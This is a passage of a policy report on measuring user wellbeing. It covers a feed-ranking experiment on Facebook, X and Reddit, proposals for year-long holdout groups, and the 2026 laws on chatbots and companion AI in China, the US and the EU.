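Wellbeing did not measurably change. The average effect on the WHO-5 scale was −0.003 SD, with a margin of error of about 0.04 SD. People's hostility towards the other party, relative to their own party, fell by 0.027 SD, but an index of experiences on the platforms worsened by 0.038 SD. The index covered whether, in the past two weeks, people had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, been affected negatively or seen something bad for the world.

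Engagement moved in different directions. The asterisks mark effects that were statistically significant at the 5% level:

| Ranking algorithm | Facebook (minutes a day) | X (minutes a day) | Experiences (SD) | Wellbeing (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promote constructive posts | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.025 | −0.006 |
| Promote constructive posts, demote toxic ones | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.016 | +0.003 |
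| Add posts that challenge political stereotypes | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.064* | +0.013 |
| Add news from reliable sources | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.068* | −0.016 |
| Show political posts that both parties would value | +0.06 | −0.51* | −0.010 | −0.013 |

The algorithm that promoted posts challenging stereotypes led people to spend more time on X, but they also reported worse experiences across the three platforms. If they had looked only at minutes, a team at X would have counted the algorithm as a success and a team at Facebook would have rejected it, but neither would have learned anything about wellbeing.

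For all five algorithms together, the paper reports a fall of 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook, a rise of 0.32 on X and a fall of 0.20 on Reddit. These figures almost exactly match its results for the two constructive-post algorithms alone, so they may not describe all five. A simple average of the five separate estimates gives a fall of 0.29 minutes on Facebook, a rise of 0.13 on X and a fall of 0.12 on Reddit.

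The wellbeing result rules out more than a small average effect, but the treatment was small. The extension worked only on computers, where participants spent about eight and a half minutes a day on the three platforms combined. Changing their phone feeds as well might have had a larger effect. Only 3,739 people completed the last survey, although drop-out was similar across the groups. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests experiences may have worsened because the team had no chance to refine its algorithms with users, or because seeing more news about the other party is depressing.

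Recruitment cost more than $400,000, and the researchers had to contact over 250,000 people. A platform could run the same comparison far more cheaply, because it already has the users and controls the feed on their phones.

### The case for long-running comparison groups

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) recommends legally requiring platforms to run such comparisons. Each year, a platform would freeze the product for a random group of users, known as a holdout, and compare them for at least 12 months with everyone who received the year's changes. It would have to measure how many people in each group stayed, what they said about their experience and how they fared on broader outcomes such as wellbeing. The holdout could still receive changes meant only to prevent immediate harm, such as suicidal ideation. The platform would publish the aggregate results, and an independent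 auditor would check them.

The institute's argument is mainly about incentives. A change that improves satisfaction over a year may reduce use in the first weeks, so teams judged by quarterly figures drop it. If companies had to publish a yearly comparison, they would want it to show that their changes had made users more satisfied. They would not have to reveal what each change was.

A holdout, a group of people who receive none of the launched changes, also avoids selection on noise, which makes the sum of the changes' measured gains overstate their total effect. Comparing other users with this group measures the total effect directly, though it can't show which change was responsible.

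Long holdouts are possible. Meta has kept some users without ads for years, Twitter kept some without personalised feeds for years, and both shared results. But most platforms run no holdout longer than a quarter, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life*.

Small companies can fairly object to the burden of a holdout. To detect an effect of 0.05 SD at a reply rate of 5%, a holdout needs about 128,000 users. That is 0.13% of a platform with 100 million users but 13% of one with a million, which is a large share to deprive of new features. A sensible law would exempt small platforms or let them test for larger effects. For a chatbot company, freezing the product would also mean running an outdated model for a year. The institute's proposals were written for recommendation systems and do not address this expense.

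Privacy is another concern, because answers about loneliness are sensitive. The institute replies that the results describe populations, so a company can publish them without exposing anyone, but the company would still hold the individual answers. An outside body could collect them instead. Regulators in Britain and Australia already survey people about their experiences online, and the institute notes that such surveys need no data from platforms. Regulators can use these surveys to check a company's claims about its users, but they can't replace the experiment without knowing who is in the holdout.

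Commercial incentives are the hardest problem. A company that profits from use could let the version the holdout group uses decay, for example by no longer retraining its models, so that the current product looks better. The institute therefore wants auditors to inspect both versions. It also wants companies to disclose the metrics they use to judge product teams, and it would be alarmed by a list that contained only engagement metrics. Anderson and colleagues see similar pressure on chatbots, since usage-based pricing and retention targets reward more conversation even when less would be better for the user.

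The proposal has one large loophole. It would require platforms to disclose how they measure long-term value to users, but it would not prescribe a method, partly because American courts protect corporate speech. Daily active use over time would be an acceptable measure, so a company could publish its retention figures as evidence of value. Readers would then have to look to the holdout surveys for a measure closer to wellbeing.

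### What the law requires in 2026

China has come closest to requiring companies to measure how users are doing. Its rules for AI companions took effect in July 2026, and Xinhua (2026) reports that they require platforms to detect emotional distress, intervene in crises and limit excessive use. Just Security reports that they also bar providers from designing a service to induce emotional dependence. The Decoder's *China proposes rules to combat AI companion addiction* describes an earlier draft that would have required providers to assess users' emotional states and levels of dependency.

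A company could comply with a requirement to detect distress by running a classifier on every conversation to flag it, without asking a random sample of users how they are. Running the classifier also intrudes on privacy more than a voluntary survey does, because it covers everyone.

American rules focus on disclosure and safety. State legislatures considered around 100 chatbot bills in 2026 and 16 became law, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026). In California, companion chatbot operators must report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention from July 2027, according to an analysis for the State Assembly. A 2024 Minnesota law requires social media platforms to disclose experiments on more than 1,000 users, including any negative effects. This could reveal wellbeing results, but only if a company chose to measure them.

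In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess risks and undergo independent audits. The AI Act requires AI companions to disclose that they are not human, a rule that IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, dates to August 2026. None of these laws appears to prescribe a particular wellbeing scale, sample size or experiment, although one of the many new state laws may do so, so for now a company that asks its users about their lives is probably doing so by choice.
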